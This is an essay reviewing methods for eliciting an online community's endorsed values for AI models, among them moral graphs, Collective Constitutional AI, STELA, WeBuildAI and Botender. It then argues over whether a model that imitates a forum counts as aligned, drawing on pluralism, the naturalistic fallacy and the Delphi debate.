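Developers can find out what members would endorse by showing them concrete replies, letting them hear one another's reasons, and then asking them again. They can turn the results into written rules for a model to follow or examples to train it on. Researchers have tried each of these steps, but none of the projects below took one online community through all of them and then checked whether a trained model followed the members' decisions.

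### Do members want a model?

A questionnaire about whether a forum's bot should be friendly or concise doesn't let members say that there shouldn't be a bot. Developers should therefore ask first whether there should be one. They should also ask separately about letting a model search the forum's posts, training it on them, and letting it reply to people, because a member might welcome a better search tool but object to a program that writes in the regulars' voice.

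Communities have objected to AI features added without their agreement, as moderators did with Reddit Answers. Some have also turned away researchers who were modelling them, including He and colleagues, who tried to survey the forums they had imitated. The moderators who refused may have been objecting to unsolicited surveys rather than to imitation, and they don't necessarily speak for everyone. But a developer who is turned away doesn't have the community's consent.

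Members may also consent to some uses of what they write but not others. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) argues that communities may not want a system to recognise or record certain speech because of privacy, cultural protocol or resistance to surveillance. It proposes letting them withdraw their recordings and control how others use them. Similarly, members of a support forum might let a model learn from their guide for newcomers but not from their accounts of relapse.

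A majority vote is a weak basis for using someone's account of their own illness, so individuals need a way to opt out even when the forum agrees. Withdrawing a post is harder once developers have trained a model on it, because its influence usually remains until they retrain the model. If the model instead looks up posts in a searchable archive, deleting the post removes it at once. Gerard and Volkova say that making alignment easier could help communities with few resources to shape AI, but warn that it could also help others exploit those communities' data.

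### Asking which values are wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tested a method they call moral graph elicitation. They recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation, and asked what a chatbot should consider when it answers a difficult request. Participants could choose a request from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son won't do his homework, or someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used.

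GPT-4 interviewed each participant. If someone answered with a slogan, it could ask what good thing the slogan was meant to protect, when they had faced a similar choice, or whom they admired for handling one well. It then wrote a "values card" summarising what the person pays attention to in such choices, which they could edit. On the programming forum, a card about independence might list signs that a beginner understands the fix and chances for them to find the next fault alone. Almost all participants (97%) arrived at a card.

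GPT-4 also wrote stories in which someone moves from one value to another. Each participant read three and judged whether the person had become wiser. The researchers define a value as wiser in a given context if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the old one, because the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it with something else. Where a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

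To rank the values, the researchers used PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages. Each value passes its score along its arrows, so a value gains more by beating a highly ranked value than by beating a low-ranked one. For n values,

score(v) = (1 − d)/n + d Σ score(u)/out(u)

The sum covers every value u with an arrow to v, out(u) is the number of arrows leaving u, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. If a value has no outgoing arrows, its score is divided equally among all the values.

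Suppose the programming forum's members consider how to answer a beginner's first question that includes no code. They agree that fixing the beginner's program is wiser than saving answerers' time, and that teaching the beginner to isolate the fault is wiser than fixing the program. The scores are 0.18 for saving time, 0.34 for fixing and 0.47 for teaching. Fixing and teaching each won one comparison, but teaching ranks higher because it beat fixing, which itself beat saving time. This ranking assumes that members would also choose teaching over saving time if asked directly, but they might not.

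The ranking can give weight to relevant experience without anyone deciding in advance who the experts are. Sixty of the conversations about abortion were with people who had had one or considered it. Their most common value, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part, but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. This evidence covers only one value on one topic. On a forum, a similar effect could give more influence to the few members who remember being mocked as beginners.

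About 89% of participants thought their own value had ended up in a fair position, and 70% said they had learned something about other people's values. But the stories may have led them towards agreement, because the researchers had GPT-4 make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom and then asked participants whether the person had become wiser. The researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Developers could check for this by having the model write each story in both directions and keeping an arrow only if participants accept its story and reject the reverse.

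The researchers left training a model to later work. They suggest identifying the context at each point in a conversation, looking up the highest-ranked value for that context, and training the model on ratings of how well its replies fit that value's card. Their study is therefore evidence that people can agree on which values are wiser, but it did not test whether a model trained on those values would serve people better.

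### Turning votes into training rules

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a model on public input. The project was a collaboration between Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. They recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography, after screening out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own, to say what rules a chatbot should follow. They cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. After moderation, 275 statements remained.

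The researchers wanted principles with support across different groups, so that a large majority couldn't impose its views. They used Polis's standard method to divide participants into two groups by how they had voted. They then scored each statement s by multiplying the estimated probabilities that someone in each group would agree with it:

consensus(s) = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2)

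Suppose 900 regulars and 100 newcomers on the programming forum vote on two rules for a bot. Joking about questions that break the rules gets 95% support from regulars and 30% from newcomers. Asking for missing code before anything else gets 85% from regulars and 88% from newcomers. In a simple count, joking has more support, 89% to 85%. But multiplying the two groups' support rates gives joking a consensus score of only 0.29, compared with 0.75 for asking.

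This protects a minority only if it is large and distinctive enough for the software to treat as a group. Scores are also hard to compare between communities with different numbers of groups, because multiplying more probabilities gives a lower result. A rule with 85% support in every group would score 0.72 with two groups and 0.44 with five.

Huang and colleagues took the top-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the constitution Anthropic used for its Claude models. They merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". In Constitutional AI, a language model compares replies using principles like these, and developers use its choices for preference training. The researchers trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same.

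About half the concepts in the two sets of principles overlapped, but the public's principles placed more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias than the other model in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes. The two models were about equally good at mathematics and language understanding, and human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were.

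The public's model also matched Americans' political opinions two to three percentage points less well in every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion, which fits the public's wish for impartiality. If they are right, following the public's principles made the model's answers less like the public's, and a developer who measured success by resemblance would have counted this as a failure.

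The study did not directly measure how well the model followed its principles, and it left the model to resolve conflicts between them. Klingefjord and his co-authors also criticise the principles as vague, citing "The AI should always do the right thing". Almost anyone can agree with that statement, but it doesn't help a model decide whether to joke about a beginner's question.

### Letting people discuss cases and revise their views

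Voting on statements doesn't require anyone to answer an objection. For *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) held discussions instead. The Google DeepMind team recruited 44 people in the United States for eight video focus groups, two each for women, Latino, African American and Southeast Asian people. An online forum could use the same procedure, although these groups were demographic.

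Participants first rated the chatbot's behaviour in several short conversations and explained their ratings. They then discussed the conversations for 90 minutes with a professional moderator and rated them again anonymously. In one example, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship, and the chatbot replies that five years in industry make them ineligible. A participant said the chatbot should have admitted that it couldn't tell whether the engineer was eligible and should have suggested somewhere that could assess their situation.

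Two researchers independently drafted rules from such comments, then compared and merged their drafts. Outside experts checked that the wording was faithful to what participants had said. One of the 38 final rules forbids assuming a user's identity, preferences or intentions unless the user has stated them. A model that followed this rule on the programming forum would not treat a beginner as lazy because they hadn't posted their code.

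The researchers compared the focus groups' rules with those that developers had written for Claude, Llama 2 and Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot. About 21% of the groups' rules concerned impartiality, compared with 4% of Sparrow's and none of Claude's or Llama 2's. Only 11% concerned avoiding harm, compared with 31% to 73% of each developer's rules. The researchers did not train a model on the groups' rules.

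The choice of examples may have influenced these results. The researchers selected ambiguous conversations, mostly about offensive speech towards each group. Participants never raised the long-term dangers of AI, which appear in Claude's rules, perhaps because none of the examples involved them. To reduce this problem, the researchers asked the first focus group from each community what the examples had missed, and used the answers to choose examples for the second. Similarly, a forum whose members discuss only rude replies could end up with no rules about wrong answers.

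Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, gave people more opportunity to test their principles. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that matches surplus food with organisations that need it. Its staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations helped design an algorithm to rank possible recipients. The same process could also help a community's members decide which replies a language model should prefer.

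Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should receive a donation. The options differed in factors such as travel time and the local poverty rate. Software learned a weight for each factor from the person's choices, and scored option x as

score(x) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

where each x is the value of a factor and each β is its weight. Participants then wrote their own scoring rules and tried them on new cases. Most of those who continued answered further questions to retrain their models. Finally, they saw where the trained model and their own rules disagreed, and chose the one that better represented their beliefs.

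Some people changed their minds. One volunteer had sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones, but decided while writing rules that size shouldn't matter. The type of question also affected the answers. A staff member gave more weight to travel time when comparing cases, and more to poverty and income when writing rules. She eventually chose the model trained on her comparisons because she thought it better reflected what mattered in practice.

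The model that better predicts someone's choices is not always the one they endorse. For one representative of a recipient organisation, the model trained on his comparisons predicted 90% of his later choices, while his own rules predicted 76%. He still chose the rules, because he thought policy should follow from principles and didn't trust his case-by-case answers. But ten of the 15 people who completed the process preferred the model trained on their comparisons, often because they had built it last and it reflected their current thinking.

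To combine the results, Lee and colleagues used the Borda rule. Each person's model ranks all m options and gives m − 1 points to its first choice, m − 2 to its second, and so on. Suppose ten forum members rank three replies to a beginner:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Joke | Request for code | Long lesson |
| 3 | Long lesson | Request for code | Joke |
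| 3 | Request for code | Long lesson | Joke |

If only first choices counted, the joke would win with four votes. Under the Borda rule, the request for code wins with 13 points, ahead of the lesson with 9 and the joke with 8. Popular votes on a forum resemble a count of first choices, because they record what people like most but not what else they would accept.

Nearly all the participants thought influence should depend on people's roles. On average, they gave 46% of the voting power to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. The researchers ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 past donations. It distributed them much more evenly than staff had and cut the typical distance from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. But the people who ate the food took no part, and staff at recipient organisations represented their interests. A forum would make the same compromise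 if regulars spoke for beginners.

### Trials with online groups

*Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2025) let members of six communities on Discord, a group-chat platform, redesign their own bots over five days. Members proposed changes in plain language, and the software showed how the bot would behave in invented situations that were likely to reveal gaps in the instructions or disagreements among members. For example, if a programming forum told its bot always to ask for code, the software might invent a beginner whose employer forbids sharing it. Members could discuss the cases, vote on them, and put a change into effect once enough people agreed.

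In a separate experiment, participants found these situations more useful than ordinary test cases for improving the bot and revealing disagreements. Members can also reverse decisions easily by editing the bot's written instructions, without retraining a model. But five days is too short to learn whether members would still endorse their choices after living with the bot. Kuo and colleagues cite Wikipedia as a cautionary example, where bots that technically skilled members built to remove vandalism unintentionally discouraged new contributors.

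*Creating Group Rules with AI* (2026) suggests that communities shouldn't leave the first draft of their rules entirely to AI. When administrators of WhatsApp groups asked Meta's chatbot to suggest rules, it offered generic ones such as "Be respectful and inclusive", whatever kind of group they described. The administrator of a computer science students' group had to ask it to include the group's existing ban on unsolicited private messages. Some suggestions were useful, such as asking people in a group that relied on audio messages to speak slowly and clearly. But these were administrators' judgements, and other members might have wanted different rules.

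### What Meta's Community Alignment dataset measures

For Meta's Community Alignment dataset, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) paid 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose their favourite from sets of four AI replies (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). Despite the dataset's name, its 233,319 comparisons record individuals' preferences among the replies they saw, not decisions made by a community. People also explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons, but they didn't discuss it with one another.

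The study is still useful for communities because it shows how much the available options matter. In a separate survey of 15,000 people, the usual English replies of 21 language models matched only 41% of people's preferences on two broad dimensions of values. When the researchers generated four replies in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking a model for four replies that represented diverse values raised that share to 60%.

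Training on the more varied replies also made it much easier to steer a model towards a chosen value. If the programming forum's developers offer members a choice of four courteous paragraphs, they won't learn that members would have preferred two blunt but helpful sentences.

### Reflection, cost and turnout

The methods differ greatly in how much they ask of people.

| Method | People | What each person did | Opportunity for reflection |
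|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | Chose between AI replies, typically 67 times | Low: mostly immediate choices |
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 | Voted on about 38 statements | Low: saw other people's ideas but did not have to respond to objections |
| Moral graph elicitation | 500 | Spent about 15 minutes on an interview and on judging stories | Moderate: had to explain a value and consider alternatives |
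| STELA | 44 | Spent two hours on a survey and a group discussion | High: heard other people's reasons and rated the examples again |
| WeBuildAI | 23, of whom 15 finished | Attended four or five sessions over a year | High: compared principles with cases and revised both |

WeBuildAI comes closest to endorsement on reflection, because its participants could see what their principles implied and change them. None of the methods guarantees it. A discussion can pressure people to conform, and someone may revise a rule several times without learning an important fact, such as how many beginners leave the programming forum after a mocking reply.

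Asking members to reflect more usually costs more per person. Bergman and colleagues paid participants $150 each, or $6,600 in total, not counting moderators, experts and analysis. A volunteer-run forum may not be able to afford this, but it could hold a few discussions to develop rules and then ask a larger random sample of members to vote on them, so that people with time for long meetings don't decide everything.

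Low turnout can reverse a survey's result. In the forum described earlier, 41% of the 300 posters and 60% of the 700 lurkers support a ban on mockery, or 54% of members overall. If 20% of posters but only 3% of lurkers respond to a survey, the sample contains 60 posters and 21 lurkers, and only about 46% of respondents support the ban. Weighting the two groups by their true sizes brings the figure back to 54%, but only if the lurkers who responded resemble those who didn't. With only 21 lurkers in the sample, the estimate of their support could easily be off by 20 percentage points.

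High turnout doesn't help if members can't affect the outcome. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) warns of "participation-washing", in which a company appears inclusive while using people as cheap or free labour and giving them no real influence. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviews the ten projects in OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme, which also supported moral graph elicitation. It finds that the projects shared several largely unspoken assumptions, and encourages participation that comes from outside the technology industry. A forum's members have more control if they can choose the questions, reject the model and see what the developer did with their answers.

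### Why a model can't just pick up the rules by watching

Finding out a community's rules would take much less work if a model could infer them by observing the community. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a group of AI agents that discussed difficult exam questions. The established agents all followed a hidden rule, such as including a certain symbol or replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble", and they withheld their reasoning from any new agent that broke it. The newcomer had a reason to learn the rule, since the other agents' reasoning helped it answer correctly.

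A record of the last ten discussions wasn't enough for the newcomer to follow the group's rule, even when the newcomer used a frontier model. It did much better with an extra component that edited its messages to fit the rule. The researchers then gave individual agents harmless quirks that nobody enforced, such as always using a particular word. The newcomer copied these too, and the versions that followed the real rule best also tended to copy the most quirks. Components designed to focus on which messages the group had punished reduced the copying but didn't stop it.

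The researchers also tested quirks that put the copier at a disadvantage, by limiting the newcomer to 200 words and giving other agents long-winded habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Children copy pointless actions less when copying has a downside, but most of the models kept copying and ran short of space. With the component that had previously worked best, accuracy and rule-following both fell by more than half.

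These were artificial rules in a group of machines, so the rules of real forums may be easier to infer, especially if the forums publish them. But the results are a reason to doubt that a model would distinguish the programming forum's rule about posting code from its regulars' habit of sarcasm. Even a model that did this perfectly would learn only what the community enforces. People sometimes enforce norms they privately reject, so developers would still have to ask members which norms they endorse.

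### Using imitation as one part of the design

Imitation can still be useful if it doesn't decide how the model treats people. The model can learn vocabulary, technical knowledge and tone from the forum's posts, and the values that members have endorsed can determine how it uses them. A written rule can settle conflicts between the posts and those values. The projects above tested only parts of such a design.

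One way to build it is to generate several candidate replies and discard any that break the members' rules. The model then sends the remaining reply that sounds most like the forum:

reply = the y in A(x) with the highest p(y | x)

As before, p is the imitation model's probability, and A(x) is the set of candidate replies to x that follow the rules. If no candidate follows them, the model should give no reply or pass the question to a person.

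A strict rule that rejects mocking replies, however typical they are, would be more reliable than adding a bonus for good behaviour to the fidelity score. Suppose a mocking reply has a probability of 0.60 and a helpful one 0.10. Their fidelity scores, the logarithms of these probabilities, are −0.5 and −2.3. A bonus of 1 for following the rules would raise the helpful reply only to −1.3, still below the mocking one.

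Strict rules need an accurate checker, though. Suppose 12 of 20 candidates are mocking and the checker has an independent 5% chance of missing each one. There is then a 46% chance that at least one gets through, and the model would probably choose it because it sounds most like the forum. Developers should therefore also remove mocking replies from the training text, so that the model produces fewer mocking candidates. If only one in 20 were mocking, the chance would fall to 5%.

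Now return to the beginner with the endless loop. Left to itself, the imitation model would probably say that nobody here is a mind reader. Suppose that after discussing cases like this one, members have agreed on three rules:

1. Ask for missing information without commenting on the person.
2. Give beginners a way to find the fault themselves.
3. Keep the forum's usual style unless it conflicts with the first two rules.

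The first rule excludes the remark about mind readers, and the second excludes a reply that only asks for the code. The model has learned from the archive that such loops usually test a value that never changes, and that members ask for the shortest example that shows the problem. The third rule lets it skip greetings, as forum members usually do. It might reply: "Post the loop, cut down to the fewest lines that still hang. Meanwhile, print the value your condition tests on every pass. If it never changes, that's your bug." It could add a link to the guide for first posts.

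If the beginner's employer doesn't let them share the code, the second rule still applies, so the model could suggest writing a ten-line loop with made-up names that fails in the same way.

Before using the model, the forum should have regulars, lurkers and beginners compare its replies with human ones without knowing which are which. Developers should also count how often the replies break the rules, which would measure adherence, something Huang and colleagues could not do. If regulars think the replies are too soft, they can propose a different rule and see how it would change the next hundred replies before anyone votes on the rule.

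## Does a model that reproduces a platform count as aligned with its community?

A model that reproduces a platform is aligned with its community if "aligned" means resembling the community, but not if it means serving the community. Both definitions have defenders, and each has several versions. Three imaginary models help tell the versions apart.

- The hostile copy imitates the programming forum from the earlier example, where 47% of comments mock newcomers although nine in ten members disapprove.
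- The moderated copy imitates r/AskHistorians as it looks after moderators have removed the bad answers.
- The formal helper answers the programming forum's beginners patiently and follows rules that members have endorsed, but in long, stiff sentences that no regular would write.

| What "aligned" means | Hostile copy | Moderated copy | Formal helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| It writes as the posters write | Yes | Yes | No |
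| It gives each answer as often as a chosen group would | Yes for posters, no for all members | Yes for posters, unknown for readers | Probably not |
| It reflects a perspective or value that someone specifies | Only if they specify the forum's manner | Yes for its manner, probably for its standards | Yes for a value, no for the manner |
| It follows values that don't depend on what people do | No | Partly, through the moderators' rules | Yes, if the rules express sound values |
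| It does what members would endorse on reflection | Probably not | Only if they endorse the rules | Yes |

The top row is the criterion that Chu and colleagues used.

### Pluralism as a reason to match a community

The best theoretical case for "yes" comes from Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. They argue that ordinary preference training fits a model to the average person and treats differences between people as noise. They want models to be pluralistic, or able to represent different values and perspectives, and define three ways to do this. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. A steerably pluralistic model faithfully reflects a particular perspective on request. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

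For a population G, distributional pluralism requires that for every prompt x and answer y,

p(y | x) = P(y | x, G)

where p is the model's probability and P is the share of G who would give that answer. Sorensen and colleagues suggest training on more of a population's text as one way to get there, because the usual training penalty rewards a model for matching frequencies. If G is the forum's posters, weighted by how much they post, the hostile copy meets the definition. By this standard, imitation is a form of pluralistic alignment.

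But the result depends on the choice of G. If G were every member of the programming forum, and 10% of them chose mockery as the reply a beginner should get, the hostile copy would mock beginners nearly five times as often as it should and would no longer count as aligned. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), which still uses the same three categories, calls for researchers to state whose judgements define success.

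Models' answers can also differ widely from those of any population. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to multiple-choice opinion surveys with people's answers, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The base version of Google's Gemma was 0.36 from Americans' answers, and the version trained as an assistant was 0.52 away. In almost every other pair they tested, the assistant version was also further away than the base version. They put the distance between Americans' and Japanese people's answers at 0.26, which is smaller than either Gemma version's distance from Americans.

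A distributionally pluralistic model matches a population's opinions, so it repeats harmful ones as often as people voice them unless developers also restrict it to reasonable answers. The researchers recommend this kind of pluralism for simulating populations and studying culture, but say it may be undesirable in controlled settings such as customer support. A bot that answers beginners is more like customer support than a survey. So although their theory is the one that most clearly counts imitation as alignment, they don't recommend imitation for the job a forum's assistant would do.

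Steerable pluralism requires a reply to be consistent with a specified attribute, or to follow from it. The attribute can be a cultural group, a school of thought or a single value. The hostile copy passes if someone asks for the programming forum's manner, but if they ask for a model that helps beginners learn to find their own mistakes, it fails and the formal helper passes. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), which studies models that make decisions for organisations, takes steering to mean adopting a policy and not just mimicking its outputs. In one of the areas it tested, models that differed greatly in how well they followed an organisation's reasoning were about equally accurate in their final decisions, so testing outputs alone couldn't show which organisation's values a model was applying.

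### Authenticity, self-determination and neutrality

A defender of imitation could appeal to self-determination: members should decide how people talk on their forum, and a developer who makes the model politer may be imposing outsiders' manners. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) links steerable pluralism to the sovereignty of users, an idea that extends easily to communities. The worry about imposed manners is realistic, since Sorensen and colleagues cite research finding that many language models lean towards the perspectives of white, male, wealthy and liberal Americans. A correction that appears neutral may therefore reflect one group's taste.

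But self-determination requires a decision, and nobody on the programming forum decided that 47% of comments should mock newcomers. That figure is a by-product of who posts and how often. The formal helper has a better claim to express the community's self-determination, because members discussed and approved its rules. The moderated copy falls in between, because it reflects deliberate rules but moderators made most of the decisions.

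Authenticity is a separate argument for fidelity. People in a cancer support group may joke about death in ways that shock outsiders, and a model that left out the jokes would misrepresent them. This is a good argument when someone uses the model to learn about the group, but a much weaker one when the model talks to the group's members. The jokes are authentic and acceptable partly because the person telling them is ill too, which a model is not.

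The third argument is that nobody can correct a community from a neutral standpoint. Sorensen and colleagues concede that pluralism itself may "never be completely neutral". It can therefore seem more modest to leave the archive as it is.

Copying isn't neutral either, since a developer still chooses which posts to include, from which years, and how much weight to give each person. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) illustrate this in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* with the Moral Machine, an MIT Media Lab website that collected over 30 million responses to dilemmas about whose lives a self-driving car should save. If its designers leave race out of the dilemmas, a car based on the responses won't learn racial prejudice from them. But the omission is an ethical choice, and the result is neither an accurate picture of the culture nor a considered ethical position.

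The argument also depends on the assumption that any correction has to come from outside the community. But nine in ten members of the programming forum already disapprove of the mockery, so a developer can see that the archived posts conflict with the members' own views without needing a neutral standpoint.

### The missing premise

In their earlier paper, Kim and colleagues contrast mimetic alignment, which imitates what people do and say, with anchored alignment, which ties a machine to intrinsic values, those worth having for their own sake, such as honesty, fairness and health. A mimetic machine would be as honest as the average person, while an anchored one would always be honest except in familiar cases such as misleading a gunman who asks where your spouse is.

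Their objection to pure imitation is that it commits the naturalistic fallacy. The philosopher G. E. Moore introduced the term in 1903, and Kim and colleagues use it for arguments that reach a normative conclusion from descriptive premises alone. They state the rule formally, roughly as

(N(c) and G(c)) → N(p)

N(c) means that the conclusion is normative, G(c) that the premises are its only grounds, and N(p) that at least one premise is normative. G(c) excludes a logical trick in which a valid inference adds an unrelated normative claim to its conclusion. For example, "few people tell the truth" entails that either not everyone tells the truth or deception is ethical. The premise is relevant only to the first half of that conclusion, so it doesn't support the claim that deception is ethical.

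An argument for using the hostile copy as the forum's assistant might go as follows.

1. About 47% of the forum's comments mock newcomers.
2. A community's assistant ought to write as the community's posters write.
3. Therefore, this forum's assistant ought to mock newcomers in about 47% of its comments.

This argument needs the second line to avoid the fallacy. That line makes the argument valid, so the only remaining question is whether the line is true.

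Kim and colleagues imagine an opponent who offers "machines ought to have our values" as the missing premise. They accept that it makes a normative conclusion possible, but consider it flawed for two reasons. First, most people cheat a little, and machines that copied them would do harm. Second, they call the premise self-defeating, because "even humans do not want to have the values they observe in other humans". People expect to see both good and bad behaviour in others and don't want to adopt all of it. The 2019 paper calls a similar premise "unacceptable on its face" and points out that whole societies have condoned slavery and racism.

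This reply works against the second line of the forum argument, but it doesn't show that machines shouldn't have our values. "Our values" can mean the values an observer would infer from what people do, or the values people hold and would defend. Nobody wants a machine to learn from every bad habit it can observe, but many people would probably welcome one that shared the values they defend.

The reply also depends on a step from what people want for themselves to what machines should be like. A vegetarian may not want a hunter's values but might still accept that an assistant on a hunting forum should explain how to dress a deer. The difference matters especially for communities, because the usual reason to give a community its own model is that its values differ from other people's.

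The claim about what people want also isn't true of every community. Someone who joins r/AskHistorians may admire the care they see there and hope to learn it. Kim and colleagues provide no survey evidence for the claim, and it seems much more plausible for the hostile forum than for the moderated one.

The claim that people don't want the values they observe is itself descriptive. It counts against copying only if we add another normative premise, that what people want matters. It works best as a challenge to someone who defends imitation out of respect for the people imitated, since those people would reject the result.

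The same rule applies to models that serve endorsed values. Kim and colleagues count survey results as material for mimetic alignment, and what members would endorse on reflection is a fact about them, however carefully researchers establish it. A developer who builds the formal helper relies on the premise that a community's assistant ought to do what members would endorse. That premise still needs a defence, though it is much easier to defend than the one about copying posts, because the assistant would give members what they would stand by.

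Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that more data can't close this gap because the same recorded choice could express a deep commitment or a whim. This argument seems to combine two problems. Developers can learn something about whether a choice was a whim or a commitment by asking for reasons, since that is a fact about the person. But whether a model ought to act on a sincere commitment is an ethical question that no amount of data about the person will answer.

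### The dispute over Delphi

Researchers had a version of this argument about Delphi, a model the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang et al., 2021) describes how it was trained on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. Many of the situations came from Reddit, including a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, but paid crowdworkers made the judgements. Delphi would answer that "helping a friend" is good and that "helping a friend spread fake news" is bad. Its answers matched the crowdworkers' judgements on 92.8% of new examples.

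Delphi is a better test of mimetic alignment than Tay, because it imitated people's verdicts on behaviour, while Tay imitated the behaviour itself. Even so, Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that visitors soon got Delphi to make racist, sexist and pro-genocide statements, and that the website added a disclaimer within days. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues themselves found that Delphi called genocide wrong but okay "if it creates jobs".

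Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) argued in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that a more accurate Delphi would have the same basic faults. Delphi's makers described it as a model of descriptive ethics, which records what people believe about right and wrong. But a verdict such as "it's wrong" tells people how to act, so in the critics' view any model that produces such verdicts is normative, whatever its makers intend.

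They also objected to averaging moral judgements. In a contest described in 1907, the average of people's guesses at an ox's weight was very close to the truth. Averaging could work there because the ox had a weight that someone could check. Moral questions have no comparable measurement, so the average tends to reflect whatever most people already think. In parts of Europe, for example, most people hold anti-Roma views, and a model trained on their judgements could learn to approve of discrimination.

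The critics also said that ethical views improve through argument, and that a model of this kind gives people nobody to argue with. They called the approach "populism without democracy", because it appeals to the majority without letting anyone take part. Crowdworkers can answer for their own judgements, but they cannot control the new ones that a model makes from them. A later version, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022), added that such a model can at best mimic one population at one point in time.

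Jiang, Hwang and colleagues answered in a revised version of their paper by comparing Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported people's moral views since 1981 without endorsing them. Claiming that everyone should follow the majority would take a further argument, which they said they weren't making. They also rejected the charge that contradictory judgements are useless for building a consistent ethics. Reflective equilibrium, for instance, starts from conflicting judgements, and only the finished theory has to be consistent.

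They seem right about that last point, but the comparison with a survey is only partly convincing. A survey gives the share of respondents who called something wrong, whereas Delphi outputs only the judgment that it is wrong. A label such as "most of our crowdworkers would call this wrong" would remove much of the difference, so the critics go too far when they treat every moral prediction as a prescription. But the researchers also used Delphi to pick the most morally positive sentences for a story generator, so its judgments affected the generated stories in a way that survey results don't by themselves.

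An imitation model's role can change in the same way. When moderators run the hostile copy privately to see how newcomers are likely to fare, its output works like a survey result. When the same model replies to a beginner, it mocks that person instead of reporting that members mock people.

Descriptive and normative questions are easily confused, as one test of Delphi shows. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups to make statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them, but only 0.2% when the researchers changed "have" to "should have". They took this as a sign that Delphi had learned people's aspirations as well as their biases. Some of the original errors may also have been descriptive answers to a question the researchers meant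 normatively, since many poor people can't in practice exercise the rights they have.

By 2025 the researchers had moved some way towards their critics' position. They still preferred to learn from many people's judgements, partly because this leaves less room for researchers' own values, though they doubted complete neutrality was possible. But they also tried top-down corrections. They collected new judgements on about 78,000 of the public's queries, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and used these to train an improved version. Its rejections fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. Another version combined Delphi's predictions with explicit moral rules such as "do not kill". It did 3.7% better on morally charged trick questions and 2% worse on ordinary ones. The researchers concluded that Delphi was not ready to be an authoritative guide for anyone's decisions.

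### Treating imitation as evidence

On a middle position, a community's behaviour is evidence about its values, but a model should not aim to reproduce that behaviour. Kim and colleagues developed one version, called hybrid alignment, in which ethical principles set the conditions for an action to be acceptable and observation helps establish whether those conditions hold.

The main example is the generalisation principle. Someone who steals a watch from a shop because they want it and can get away with it has to suppose that everyone with those reasons would do the same. But then the shop would install better security, and the thief couldn't get away with it. The theft fails the test because the reasons for it would no longer hold if everyone acted on them.

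Observation matters when the outcome depends on local custom. In some places, drivers push into traffic without waiting for a gap. The practice passes the test where other drivers expect it and make room, because traffic still flows when everyone does it, but it may cause a crash where nobody expects it. A machine could learn from people's behaviour which kind of place it was in. It would be learning a fact that its own principles make relevant, without adopting the local drivers' ethics.

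Similarly, suppose a regular on the programming forum mocks beginners because it gets a laugh and there is always another beginner to mock. If everyone with those reasons did the same, beginners might stop coming, leaving no one to mock. Whether they would stop is a factual question that the archive could help answer. But if beginners kept coming however badly people treated them, the mockery would satisfy the generalisation principle, which suggests that the principle isn't enough on its own.

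Kim and colleagues also use a principle of autonomy, which forbids interfering with other people's ethical plans without their informed or implied consent. Drivers, for example, implicitly accept the customs of the road when they drive. Regulars who have traded insults for years may have accepted them in the same way, but a beginner who just arrived hasn't. A model could therefore learn from the archive that insults are friendly among regulars and still have a reason not to insult a newcomer.

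Kim and colleagues note that when trainers shield a machine from bad behaviour, its norms come from the trainers' principles and not from observed human values. On r/AskHistorians, moderators did this shielding before any developer was involved. The moderated copy owes much of its good conduct to their rules, so its success is not evidence that copying works without principles, though it does suggest that a community can supply those principles itself.

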